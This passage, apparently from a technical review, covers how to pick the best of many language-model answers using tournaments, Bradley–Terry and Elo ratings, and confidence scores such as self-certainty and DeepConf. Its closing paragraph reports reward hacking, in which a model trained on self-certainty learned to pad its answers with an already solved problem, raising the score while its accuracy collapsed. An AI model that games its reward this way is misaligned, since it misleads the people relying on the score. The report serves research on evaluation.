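In the left column, B does well early by beating C, but once C has mostly gone, B has to face A. In the right column, A does well while there are plenty of C answers to beat, and then B takes over, so success rises and then falls, as it did for best-of-N with a flawed reward model. A league is therefore vulnerable to a wrong answer that often beats bad answers, and a knockout to one that often beats the correct answer.

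On real questions, these weaknesses seem to reduce accuracy by about the same amount. Chen and colleagues ran round-robins among 16 candidates on GPQA, and the accuracy of their mixed pair of models rose from 45% with one answer to 53%. On the same candidates, the league did slightly better than the knockout in some settings and slightly worse in others. The full league is therefore inefficient, since it compares 120 pairs and the knockout compares 15. When they compared each candidate with only a few randomly chosen opponents, accuracy levelled off at four or five opponents.

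### Allowing for the strength of opponents

With only four opponents each, some candidates get an easier draw than others. The usual correction is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each candidate a single strength s and assumes that

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_i − s_j)).

Each candidate i has a strength s_i and a weight w_i = e^(s_i), and the odds that i beats j are w_i to w_j. Fitting this model means finding the strengths that make the observed results most likely.

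Suppose A beats B in three matches out of four, B beats C in three out of four, and A and C never meet. The odds are 3 to 1 in both pairings, so weights of 9, 3 and 1 fit the results exactly. The model predicts that A would beat C with odds of 9 to 1, or nine times in ten. Suppose a fourth candidate, D, has played only C and won four matches out of five. D has the highest raw win rate, at 80% to A's 75%. But its wins came against the weakest candidate, so its weight is only 4, and the model predicts that A would beat it 69% of the time.

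Elo ratings, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess, do the same job one match at a time. The expected score of player i against player j is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_j − R_i)/400)),

where R is a player's rating. This is the Bradley–Terry formula on another scale, on which a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1 and a 191-point lead means odds of 3 to 1. After each match, the winner's rating rises by a fixed step, say 32, times the difference between 1 and the winner's expected score, and the loser's rating falls by the same amount. A favourite with a 191-point lead gains 8 points by winning and drops 24 by losing. If it wins three matches in four, these changes cancel, and its lead stays where a Bradley–Terry fit would put it.

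Elo suits a pool that keeps growing, because a new candidate can join at any time without refitting every rating. But the ratings depend on the order of the matches and never fully converge.

Neither method would correct the league's ranking in the example where B outscores A. When every pair of candidates has met equally often, Bradley–Terry ranks them in the same order as a count of wins. It goes wrong because it assumes that one number per candidate explains all its results. Based on matches against C, which A wins 60% of the time and B wins 90% of the time, the model would predict that B beats A 86% of the time, but B actually loses to A 60% of the time.

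### What rankings have achieved

*OpenDeepThink* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) uses one model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, both to write 20 programs for a contest problem and to judge them. The judge compares each program with four random others, and the system ranks the pool with a Bradley–Terry fit that counts a tie as half a win for each side. It keeps the top quarter, drops the bottom quarter, and has the model rewrite the top three-quarters using the judge's criticisms. After three rounds, the judge compares each program with ten others, and the top-ranked program is the answer. This takes about 285 calls per problem.

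The results for the first pool, before any rewriting, show what the ranking does by itself. On 192 programming problems, a random candidate was correct 61% of the time and the top-ranked one 72%, against an oracle ceiling of 83%. Forty comparisons therefore captured half of the available gain. On the 64 hardest problems they captured less, with 23% correct between a starting point of 11% and a ceiling of 50%. The full system reached 83% overall and 50% on the hardest problems. (Rewriting creates new answers, so the first pool's ceiling doesn't limit it.)

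Zhou and colleagues tested whether ranking still mattered after rewriting by comparing their method with one that had a similar budget. The other method revised each program six times, then chose one using eight pointwise verdicts per program. On the hardest problems, an average of 33% of its final programs were correct, compared with 36% for theirs, but the program it chose was correct 41% of the time, compared with 50%.

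They attribute this to the judge's accuracy on pairs. In a test on 500 pairs of one correct and one wrong program, the pairwise judge picked the correct one 86% of the time, while the pointwise judge was right about both programs in only 59% of pairs. That comparison overstates the pairwise judge's advantage, because guessing would score 50% on the pairwise test and 25% on the pointwise test. A fairer test would use the pointwise verdicts to choose between the two programs, with a coin flip when the verdicts agree. Based on the published error rates, this method would pick the correct program about 79% of the time, which would reduce the pairwise judge's lead from 27 points to 7.

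The system did worse on questions where correctness is harder to check. On 82 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many subjects, the top-ranked answer's accuracy fell from 58.5% to 54.3% over two rounds of rewriting, while a majority vote gained 3.1 points. Accuracy rose in mathematics, biology and physics and fell steeply in the humanities and social sciences. Most of these subject groups had ten questions or fewer, so the pattern may be partly due to chance.

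Extra compute can be used to generate more candidates or to compare each one with more opponents. Zhou and colleagues simulated this trade-off on ten hard problems for which they had judged every pair among 40 candidates. With 120 calls, the best split was 20 candidates with ten opponents each. When more calls were available, it was better to use them mainly for adding candidates.

Thousands of programs are too many to rank one by one, so Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) ranked groups of programs in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*. They tested this method on the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. The open model gpt-oss-120b wrote 5,000 programs for each part of each problem. The system ran them all on 100 test inputs and grouped those that gave identical outputs. It then took the program with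 the longest reasoning from each group, compared it with ten random opponents, and ranked the groups by number of wins.

Ranking programs by their record against others scored 446.75 points out of 600, enough for a gold medal. Submitting programs at random scored 300, and the better of two rankings based on how many programs agreed scored 314. Agreement is a weak signal here because correct programs are rare. Comparing each program with more than ten others added little.

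This result is only limited evidence about picking a single answer, because the contest allows 50 submissions per problem and counts the best result on each part, so the ranking only had to put a good program on a shortlist. When Samadi and colleagues instead ranked groups by the average mark out of ten that the judge gave in the same matches, the score was 441. The difference from ranking by wins is small for a single run, so counting wins may matter less than having the judge read two programs together. The tournament also used 7.3 billion tokens, as many as writing the programs.

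A judge that reads whole programs may respond to their style instead of their correctness. *ExPairT-LLM* (Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) avoids this by showing the judge only what the programs do. It runs 25 candidate programs on five inputs and groups them by output. The groups then compete in a round-robin. For each pair, the judge reads the task, the inputs and both lists of outputs, and picks the list that fits the task better. Next, the judge looks for an input on which two programs in the group with the most wins would give different outputs. If the system runs both and confirms the difference, it splits the group and holds another round-robin.

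Grouping reduces the number of queries a full round-robin needs. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks, the system needed about 26 queries per task on average, although the worst case is 600. Across three benchmarks and five generators, its success rate was 13.0 points higher on average than that of the best rival method. Replacing the round-robin with a rule that picks the largest group lowered success on HumanEval by 24.6 points. These figures leave out tasks on which all the candidates were correct or all were wrong, so a perfect selector would score 100%. The judge, OpenAI's o1-mini, was also stronger than the models that wrote the programs. Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen measured its accuracy on output pairs in two cases, and it was right 87% and 96% of the time.

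They also prove a lower bound on the chance that the correct group finishes first, but under strong assumptions. One is that any two wrong groups are evenly matched, which rules out the example in which B wins the league by beating C. Another is that the judge's errors are independent. They justify this on the grounds that separate calls to a model share no memory, but a misconception in the model can still cause the same error in several calls.

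Open-ended answers may have no output to compare. Google's AI co-scientist proposes research hypotheses, stages simulated debates between them and gives each an Elo rating, which also steers its later attempts. Google DeepMind (2026) still described an Elo-based "idea tournament" as part of the system in May 2026, when *Nature* published a paper on it. Google Research checked the ratings on questions with known answers from GPQA Diamond and found that higher-rated answers were more likely to be correct. It also cautions that the ratings are the system's own evaluations and aren't based on independent ground truth. The correlation is encouraging, but it doesn't show how well the ratings choose among answers to the same question. Ratings that work on exam questions also may not work on untested hypotheses.

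### Whether a judge's preferences form a ranking

Ranking makes sense only if the judge's preferences don't run in circles. A judge that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A has produced a circular triad, and no ordering of the three answers agrees with all its verdicts. In 1940 the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed a measure of this, the coefficient of consistency:

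ζ = 1 − (circular triads found) / (largest number possible).

A judge whose choices contain no cycles has a ζ of 1. In large pools, ζ is close to 1 − 4r, where r is the share of all triples that are circular. A judge that picks winners by coin flip makes about a quarter of triples circular, so its ζ is about 0.

Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, measured ζ for three small open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models compared homeless households seeking housing, or patients arriving at an emergency department, and decided whose case was more pressing, in pools of 325 to 698 cases. ζ ranged from about 0.79 to 0.93, so between 2% and 5% of triples were circular. Coin flips would produce far more cycles, but even at these rates a pool of 20, which has 1,140 triples, would contain roughly 20 to 60.

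Pokharel and colleagues also report that the share of circular triples stayed the same as the pool grew. They contrast this with a Bradley–Terry model with evenly spaced strengths, where the share would shrink towards zero because most triples would contain candidates far apart in strength. But their smaller pools were random samples of the full ones, and a random triple is as likely to be circular in a random sample as in the whole set, so the result was guaranteed and is not evidence against Bradley–Terry. It does carry over to best-of-N, where extra candidates come from the same generator and don't widen the range of quality, so a larger pool should have the same share of circular triples as a small one.

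In simulated round-robins of 50 items, Bradley–Terry, a simple count of wins and a third method were almost equally accurate, so the quality of the comparisons mattered far more than how they were combined. On the real cases, Qwen, the model with the most cycles, usually also gave the most stable ranking from one run to the next, so getting the same ranking twice doesn't prove that the comparisons behind it agree with each other. A high ζ doesn't prove accuracy either, because a judge that always prefers the longer answer would score a perfect 1. These models are small, and judging people's needs differs from judging answers to one question, so the rates for a strong model choosing among solutions could be quite different.

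When a cycle includes the correct answer, the outcome depends on luck in either format. Suppose there is one copy each of A (correct), B and C, and the judge always prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. In a knockout, one candidate chosen at random skips the first round and always wins, because the first match eliminates the only rival that could beat it. In a league, all three finish with one win each, and the tie is broken at random. The correct answer has a one in three chance in both formats.

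In larger pools, the league's choice depends on which answer the generator writes most often. If B makes up 60% of samples and the others 20% each, the league scores are 0.7 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.3 for C. A, the correct answer, wins because it beats the most common one, and the league picks it more reliably as the pool grows. If C makes up the 60% instead, B scores 0.7 because it beats C, and the league picks a wrong answer.

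A knockout's accuracy doesn't converge as the pool grows. With B at 60%, it returns the correct answer 80% of the time from a pool of 32, 72% from 64, 32% from 256 and about 1% from 1,024. A eliminates the B answers, and then C, with no B answers left to beat it, eliminates A. In still larger pools, enough B answers survive to eliminate C, and the cycle starts again.

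## The case for trusting the generator's own confidence

Tournaments and leagues need a judge to read the candidates, usually several times. A program can compute a confidence score without a judge, using the token probabilities the generator already produced. Ranking 64 candidates this way takes no model calls beyond the 64 used to generate them.

In *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, Kang, Zhao and Song (2025) make the best-known case for selecting answers by the generator's own confidence. They point out that a reward model can need as many parameters as the generator, that its ratings become unreliable on text unlike its training data, and that optimising against it tends to favour answers it wrongly rates highly. A score computed from the generator's probabilities needs no further training, so it adds no second set of learned errors that could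 distort the selection. The case also depends on those probabilities containing information about whether an answer is right, which Kang and colleagues treat as a hypothesis to test.

Even if the hypothesis holds on average, the score can be wrong about a particular answer, and Kang and colleagues acknowledge that samples with "spuriously high confidence scores" can skew their selector. The score also requires access to the model's token probabilities. Anyone who runs an open model can read them, but commercial services often return only the few highest, or none.

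### From token probabilities to a score

Suppose the model writes an answer of n tokens, and let p(y_i) be the probability it gave to the token it wrote at step i, taking into account the question and everything written so far. The simplest score is the average log-probability,

A = (1/n) Σ_i log p(y_i).

Perplexity is exp(−A), where A is the average log-probability, so the candidate with the highest A also has the lowest perplexity. A model that gives probability 0.5 to every token it writes has a perplexity of 2, as if it chose between two equally likely tokens at each step.

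Neither score considers the tokens the model did not write. *Confidence, Not Perplexity* (2025) gives the example of a model that assigns a probability of 0.4 to the token it writes. The next most likely token might be nearly tied, at 0.39, or far behind, at 0.1. Perplexity is the same in both cases.

Distributional scores use the whole list of next-token probabilities. Let p_ij be the probability of vocabulary token j at step i, and V the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The entropy of step i is

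H_i = −Σ_j p_ij log p_ij.

It is 0 when one token has all the probability and log V when all tokens are equally likely. Averaging it over the answer and reversing the sign gives a confidence score. Self-certainty instead measures how far each step's probabilities lie from the uniform distribution U, using KL divergence:

C = (1/n) Σ_i KL(U ‖ p_i) = −(1/nV) Σ_i Σ_j log(V · p_ij).

Entropy weights each token's log-probability by the token's own probability, so very unlikely tokens count for little. Self-certainty instead gives every token in the vocabulary the same weight, 1/V, so most of the sum comes from the many tokens with probabilities near zero.

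The table shows the effect with a vocabulary of four tokens. It gives the scores for a single step, assuming the model writes a token with the highest probability.

| Next-token probabilities | Log-probability of the token written | Entropy | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | −0.03 | 0.17 | 2.08 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | −0.36 | 0.94 | 0.43 |
| 0.49, 0.49, 0.01, 0.01 | −0.71 | 0.79 | 1.27 |

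In the top row, self-certainty is −¼(log 3.88 + 3 log 0.04) = 2.08. The three improbable tokens contribute 2.41, and the likely one subtracts 0.34. In the bottom row two tokens are tied, yet self-certainty is three times that of the middle row, where one token is clearly the most likely. Entropy also rates the bottom row as slightly more certain than the middle one. Self-certainty therefore measures how improbable the remaining tokens are, not whether a single token is preferred. This hardly matters when the tie is between "so" and "therefore", but a tie between 7 and 8 in the middle of a calculation gets the same score.

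Real vocabularies often have more than 100,000 tokens, so the token that the model writes directly changes self-certainty by at most about 0.0001. Whole answers differ by much more. Kang and colleagues show two answers to a question about the price of 16 glasses, where one glass costs $5 and every second glass costs 60% of that. The correct answer, $64, has a self-certainty of 17.81. The wrong one applies the discount again to each new glass, arrives at $12.50 and scores 17.13. The gap of 0.68 means that the typical vocabulary token was, on average, about half as probable while the model wrote the correct solution as while it wrote the wrong one.

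They suggest that an early mistake lowers confidence in the steps that follow it. In one of their examples, the model factors a quadratic equation wrongly and then does the remaining calculations correctly. Self-certainty stays lower through those later steps than in a correct solution, whereas perplexity hardly distinguishes the two solutions. This explanation is disputed. Kim and Kim (2026) found in *Reasoning or Fluency?* that such scores mostly track local fluency.

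### Self-certainty in pools of up to 64

Kang and colleagues compared the scores on LiveBench-Math, a problem set released after their generator, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They sampled 64 answers per question and used each score to pick one from the first 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64. They averaged the results over five runs. Perplexity did well in small pools, but after 16 candidates it and the other measures levelled off or declined. Only self-certainty kept improving at 32 and 64.

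One likely reason is that every other measure gave higher confidence to longer answers, while self-certainty was almost unrelated to length. On harder MATH problems, perplexity also favoured answers that never reached a conclusion. The model had often started repeating itself in these answers, and repeated text is easy to predict. Self-certainty gave them low scores. The LiveBench-Math comparison left out answers with no readable conclusion, which removed perplexity's worst mistakes, but perplexity still levelled off there.

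Kang and colleagues conclude that a model cannot raise its self-certainty by padding an answer. This rules out one known way of exploiting a score, but others may still work.

The results against majority voting are less favourable. The table shows the percentage of questions each selector got right with the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The last column averages over LiveBench-Math, GSM8K, MATH and a test of predicting Python code's output, each at a small and a large pool size.

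| Selector | MATH, N = 8 | MATH, N = 64 | Average over four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First candidate with a readable answer | 49.08 | 49.09 | 47.94 |
| Highest self-certainty | 54.63 | 56.70 | 52.71 |
| Majority vote | 58.60 | 63.40 | 56.15 |
| Vote weighted by self-certainty | 59.06 | 63.51 | not given |
| Rank-weighted vote (p = 1.2) | 58.86 | 64.10 | 56.51 |
| Highest average self-certainty per answer | 46.92 | 32.94 | not given |

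Self-certainty did better than taking the first answer but worse than voting, trailing it on MATH by 4.0 points at N = 8 and 6.7 at N = 64. The result was similar for a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on mid-level MATH problems. In a single trial, increasing the pool from 4 to 64 answers raised accuracy from 83.3% to 84.1% with self-certainty and from 83.6% to 87.6% with majority voting.

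The selector in the bottom row groups the candidates by final answer, averages the self-certainty within each group and returns the answer with the highest average. At N = 8 it did worse than taking the first answer, and at N = 64 it was 16 points worse still.

The cause is the same as with the rare high-scoring wrong answer. Suppose that 32 of 64 candidates are correct and share one final answer, while the other 32 are wrong in 32 different ways. Confidence scores follow a bell curve, and correct candidates score half a standard deviation higher on average. A majority vote is always right, and picking the single most confident candidate is right about 77% of the time. Picking the answer with the highest average confidence is almost never right, because the correct answer's average stays close to half a standard deviation above the wrong candidates' mean, while the highest-scoring of the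 32 wrong candidates is usually about two above it. A larger pool brings more one-off answers, each of which could score high by chance.

This also shows that picking the most confident candidate works partly because a common answer has more chances to produce the top score, so the method acts somewhat like a vote. The averaging rule removes that advantage, so the choice depends only on confidence scores, some of which are high by chance.

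Majority voting cannot do much for programs, since almost every candidate is different, so here self-certainty is compared with other methods. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, Kang and colleagues found that self-certainty beat greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable token. It also beat universal self-consistency, which asks the model to read all the candidates and name the one most consistent with the rest. Both results held for the small Llama model and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model. Accuracy rose with N but remained far below the oracle ceiling.

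### Rank-weighted voting

Since voting uses how often an answer occurs and confidence uses how the model wrote it, Kang and colleagues combined them. Adding up the self-certainty of each answer's supporters barely changes a plain vote, because the scores are so close together. In the glasses example, the correct answer would count for only 4% more than the wrong one. So they used ranks instead, in the manner of the Borda count, an election method in which voters rank the options. They sort the N candidates from most to least confident and give the one at rank r

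v(r) = (N − r + 1)^p

votes for its final answer. With p = 0 this is a majority vote. As p grows, the most confident candidate comes to decide the result alone.

Suppose seven candidates, ordered from most to least confident, answer C, B, B, D, A, A and A, and B is correct. A majority vote picks A, and choosing the most confident candidate picks C. With p = 1, the ranks are worth 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 votes, so B wins with 11 votes, ahead of C with 7, A with 6 and D with 4. Setting p = 4 raises each of these weights to the fourth power, so C beats B by 2,401 votes to 1,921, and the selector again picks the most confident candidate's answer.

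The gain over majority voting was 0.7 points on MATH at N = 64 and averaged about 0.4 across all four benchmarks. The best p rose from 0.5 at N = 8 to 1.2 at N = 64, which suggests that confidence is more useful for ranking larger pools. But p = 2 scored only 60.02% on MATH at N = 64, well below the plain vote. Kang and colleagues recommend searching for the best value, but they chose theirs using results on the same benchmarks, so the gain may be somewhat overstated.

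### Looking for the weakest stretch

A reasoning model can write many thousands of tokens before it answers, and averaging its confidence over all of them can hide a short drop. Suppose a candidate of 20,480 tokens has a confidence of 12 for one stretch of 2,048 tokens and 17 everywhere else. Its average is 16.5, the same as that of a candidate that stays at 16.5 throughout.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, designed a method, DeepConf, around such stretches. They define the confidence of a single step from the k most probable tokens only:

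C_i = −(1/k) Σ_j log P_i(j), for j = 1 to k.

A more peaked distribution leaves less probability for the runners-up and so gives a higher score, much as in self-certainty. The method averages this score over sliding windows, typically of 2,048 tokens. It then scores a candidate by its lowest window, the mean of its lowest 10% of windows, or its last 2,048 tokens, which is called tail confidence. The selector keeps the top 10% or top 90% of candidates by this score and takes a confidence-weighted vote among them.

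Fu and colleagues generated 4,096 candidates per problem with open reasoning models, drew 512 at a time and averaged the results over 64 draws. The table gives the percentage of problems solved when they filtered by tail confidence. AIME and HMMT are mathematics contests for school students.

| Model and benchmark | Majority vote | Vote among top 90% | Vote among top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.6 | 69.9 | 83.9 |
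| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2024 | 85.3 | 86.8 | 89.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 97.0 | 97.8 | 99.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 88.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.6 | 82.7 | 75.7 |
| Average of 23 pairs of model and benchmark | 83.0 | 83.3 | 84.5 |

The 99.9% on AIME 2025 drew attention, but the test has only 30 problems, so the gain over voting is less than one problem. The 64 draws reduce the noise from sampling candidates, but not the noise from having so few questions. The average gain of 1.5 points is a better guide, though it combines large gains with large losses. Weighting the votes by confidence without discarding any candidates gave a negligible average gain, which fits what Kang and colleagues found when they added up scores.

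The drops occur when a model is confident in a wrong answer. In 20 separate comparisons using the lowest window, keeping the top 10% of answers helped in 12, by up to 9.4 points, and hurt in 8, by up to 4.7. Fu and colleagues call the harmful cases rare, which is true of individual questions but not of benchmark results. They suggest keeping the top 90% when stability matters, and accuracy at that setting stayed within a point of a plain vote.

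Filtering mattered more than which part of each candidate was used to measure confidence. Keeping the 10% of candidates with the highest average confidence over their full length gave 83.9% accuracy across the 23 pairs, compared with 84.5% when confidence was averaged over the tail. Using only the first tenth of each candidate lowered accuracy to 81.9%, probably because models spend that part restating the problem and planning.

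DeepConf can also save tokens, because it can detect a low-confidence window before an answer is finished. After the model writes 16 complete candidates, the program sets a threshold at the confidence that the top 10% of them reach. It abandons any later candidate whose current window falls below the threshold. Sampling ends when one answer holds 95% of the weighted vote, or at 512 candidates. On AIME 2025, this cut GPT-OSS-120B's token use by 85%, from 323 million to 49 million, and accuracy went from 97.1% to 97.9%. The 99.9% accuracy came from the version that writes every candidate in full, without this saving.

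Part of the saving comes from stopping the vote early, which a plain majority vote could also do without spotting bad candidates. For Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024, a vote among 512 candidates used about 200 million tokens. Abandoning the unpromising ones reduced that to 140 million, and stopping once the vote was nearly settled reduced it to 66 million.

### Newer ways to use the same signal

Liu, Liu and Ran (2026), in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, replaced the fixed formula with a learned one. NeuralConf, their small network, takes the sequence of DeepConf step scores, without the question or the text, and estimates the probability that the answer is right. They trained it on answers labelled correct or wrong, with 128 candidates per question from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, and tested it on questions not used in training.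 It separated right from wrong answers better than tail confidence did at every length they tried, and windows near the end were the most informative. Votes weighted by its estimates beat a majority vote. But NeuralConf has to be trained, so it loses the advantage that Kang and colleagues started from. Because its input contains no text, an answer's wording cannot sway it, but it can still have learned mistakes, like any other reward model.

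Hua, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compare to Correct*, keep the formulas and change how confidence enters the vote. For two different answers u and v, they pair every candidate that gives u with every candidate that gives v, and define

Y_uv = (share of pairs in which u's candidate is more confident) − (share in which v's is).

Each answer's comparative score s is its average Y against its rivals, with more weight on rivals that have more votes. The final score is the number of votes times exp(s). Suppose six candidates give answer A and four give answer B. If B's candidate is more confident in 75% of the pairs, then s is 0.5 for B and −0.5 for A, and B wins by 6.6 to 3.6. If B's candidate is more confident in only 60%, A narrowly keeps its lead, 4.91 to 4.89.

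This avoids the trap that caught the averaging rule. Since s always lies between −1 and 1, a single confident candidate can beat an answer with seven votes at the very most, and never one with eight. Over 33 combinations of model and benchmark, adding s improved the voting methods by about 2 points on average. For Qwen3-1.7B in reasoning mode, with 32 candidates per problem, the accuracies in percent were:

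| Selector | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest perplexity | 36.0 | 34.0 | 23.0 | 39.9 | 30.7 |
| Highest self-certainty | 60.7 | 46.7 | 30.7 | 42.2 | 33.3 |
| Highest DeepConf score | 62.0 | 42.7 | 28.3 | 42.9 | 34.3 |
| Majority vote | 69.5 | 47.3 | 27.0 | 44.4 | 29.9 |
| Vote adjusted by paired DeepConf scores | 75.0 | 51.3 | 30.0 | 46.7 | 34.3 |

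The pattern in Kang and colleagues' study reappears on a newer model. Perplexity is the worst confidence score on every benchmark. Voting beats choosing the most confident candidate on most benchmarks where each question has one final answer, but it loses on programming tasks. With the newer model, it also loses on HMMT. The margins of error on the contest sets are several points wide, so small differences between neighbouring rows mean little.

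Confidence can also guide an answer while the model is writing it. *Improving reasoning at inference time via uncertainty minimisation* (Legrand, Kardos and colleagues, 2026) tested this with small Qwen and Llama models, which wrote 2, 4 or 8 versions of each reasoning step, kept the one with the highest self-certainty and continued from there. On 500 hard MATH problems, this matched or beat majority voting with a comparable number of samples. It also helped on grade-school problems translated into Danish, on which the models were much weaker. Choosing among 16 versions of only the first three steps produced most of the gain.

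That emphasis on the beginning seems to contradict Fu and colleagues, who found the first tenth of a candidate to be of little use. The difference may come from the models. Legrand and colleagues used models of at most 3 billion parameters that write short solutions whose opening steps commit to a method. Reasoning models write much longer solutions and often change their approach partway through.

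### How much depends on the model

The most direct test of confidence scores on several recent reasoning models is in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues, 2026). For each question with both right and wrong candidates, the paper calculates the chance that a random correct candidate scores higher than a random wrong one. This measure, called AUROC, is 0.5 for a score that carries no information and would be 0.64 in the bell-curve example above. The table averages the results over four question sets, three from mathematics contests and one of olympiad-level science questions.

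| Model | Self-certainty | DeepConf tail confidence | Prefix consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Nemotron3-30B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Nemotron2-9B | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Ministral3-14B | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.72 |

Tail confidence beats self-certainty for every model, in line with Fu and colleagues' reasoning, but for most of them both are weak signals. By both measures, Ministral3-14B tends to be more confident when it is wrong, so filtering by confidence can lower its accuracy. On AIME 2025, it was right 34.5% of the time in a single attempt and 56.9% with a majority vote. Voting only among the top 10% of answers by tail confidence reduced accuracy to 30.4%, which is worse than a single attempt.

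*Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) found a similar split between models when it compared the quality of reasoning in the most confident candidate with that in a random one. The most confident candidate's reasoning was better for four models, by up to 0.076 on the study's scale, and worse for three, by up to 0.092. Llama-3.1-8B, the model behind most of Kang and colleagues' results, was one of the three, although its loss was small and good reasoning is not the same as a correct answer. Self-certainty is also less reliable when a model acts through tools, where it can give low scores to commands that are correct but rare, according to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026).

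Users can tell whether a model's confidence is reliable only by checking it against some questions with known answers. The method therefore needs some labelled data, though far less than training a reward model does.

Prefix consistency, the last column in the table, is Iwase and colleagues' own method and uses no token probabilities. The program cuts each candidate off three-quarters of the way through, has the model rewrite the ending and checks whether the final answer stays the same. With GPT-OSS-120B on the science questions, correct answers reappeared 66% of the time and wrong ones 22%. An answer that reappears gets a full vote, while one that appears in only one of the two versions gets a smaller vote, an eighth in the strictest setting.

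Iwase and colleagues prove that with one correct and one wrong answer, as the pool grows, a majority vote succeeds only if the generator is right more than half the time. The new vote succeeds if the generator is right more often than r_W/(r_C + r_W), where r_C and r_W are the rates at which correct and wrong answers recur when their endings are rewritten. With rates of 66% and 22%, the threshold is 25%. In their experiments, the method needed a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens than majority voting to get nearly all of voting's gain, counting the tokens in the rewritten endings. On AIME 2025, Ministral3-14B scored 61.6% with the method and 56.9% with majority voting.

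The method fails when a wrong answer is stable, because the model then returns to it as reliably as to a correct one. Nemotron2-9B came close to this on the science questions, where its correct answers came back 45% of the time and its wrong ones 37.5%. The method did no better there than a plain vote. The method also needs a chain of reasoning that the user can cut and continue, which many commercial models don't expose.

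## The case that the exploitable error only moves

Tournaments don't need a reward model, and confidence scores don't need a judge either. Sceptics argue that both keep the underlying problem, because any imperfect selector ranks some wrong answers above the correct ones, and a larger pool is more likely to contain one of these wrong answers. Changing the selector changes which wrong answers it favours and how common they are, but doesn't eliminate them.

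Selection errors are most likely on hard questions. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) argues that when answers are selected by score, adding bad candidates to a pool with a fixed number of good ones can make a good answer lose but can never make one win. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) adds that when an answer passes a check only after many failed attempts, the pass is more likely to be false. If a check accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones, about 9% of the passing answers are wrong on a question where one attempt in ten passes. That share rises to about 64% where only one attempt in 64 passes, and those are the questions for which people need large pools.

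### The score inside a tournament

With enough candidates and opponents, a league is best-of-N with a new reward, even though the judge never scores an answer directly. The league returns the candidate with the highest league score, which is an answer's average win rate against answers sampled from the generator. This score depends only on the question, the generator and the judge. The result holds even if the judge's preferences are cyclic, for example if it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

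For a knockout, the judge must also be consistent, meaning that it always gives the same verdict on a pair and its preferences contain no cycles. Its verdicts then rank the whole pool so that each candidate beats everything below it, and a candidate's rank serves as its score. The top candidate wins whatever the draw, so the knockout picks the highest score, as best-of-N does. If 1 answer in 100 is wrong and ranks at the top, the earlier best-of-N table applies unchanged, including the drop to almost zero at 1,000 candidates.

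In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove that, in general, a reward model can represent a set of preferences if and only if they contain no cycle. They use this to show which preferences reward models miss, and *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) likewise favours models of pairwise choice because they can represent cycles. But the theorem also supports the sceptic, because it means a reward model could represent all the preferences of a judge without cycles.

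Real verdicts are noisy, but the Bradley–Terry model allows for noise and still gives each answer one strength. Developers train reward models with the same formula, so a Bradley–Terry strength is effectively a reward. A reward model predicts rewards for answers outside its training data, while a tournament estimates them afresh for the N answers in the pool. Some researchers use pairwise comparisons to produce such scores. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) has models compare texts in pairs and converts the results to a single scale, such as how negative an advertisement is.

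Some judges fit a hidden score more closely than others. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two older OpenAI models compare answers that three chatbots gave to the same instruction. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were circular on 4% to 8% of instructions, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's on 21% to 23%, not far from the 25% that coin flips would give. GPT-4-Turbo was least consistent when the three chatbots were about equally good, the case most like choosing among samples from one model. Even so, its verdicts were mostly compatible with a hidden score.

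The cycles that remain do little to weaken the argument. An answer that beats every rival wins any knockout with reliable verdicts, even if the other answers form cycles. Liu, Long and colleagues show that with three or more voters whose rankings vary at random, such an unbeatable answer becomes rare as the number of answers grows (for three voters, its probability shrinks roughly as 1/√n). But judges trained on much the same text probably disagree far less than random voters. When no answer is unbeatable, the winner depends more on the draw, which doesn't favor the correct answer.

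A confidence score needs none of this reasoning because it is a single number from the start, but it has a known exploit. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) trained small models with self-certainty as their only reward. When a fixed copy of the starting model computed the score, the model in training learned after about 100 updates to append a second, already solved problem to its answer. Its self-certainty rose and its accuracy collapsed. The exploit did not appear when the model in training computed the score itself. Kang and colleagues had concluded that padding could not raise self-certainty, but padding with easy text evidently can. *Know When to Explore* (2025) also reported reward hacking in early runs with a certainty reward, and rescaled the scores within each group of answers to avoid rewarding extreme probabilities.

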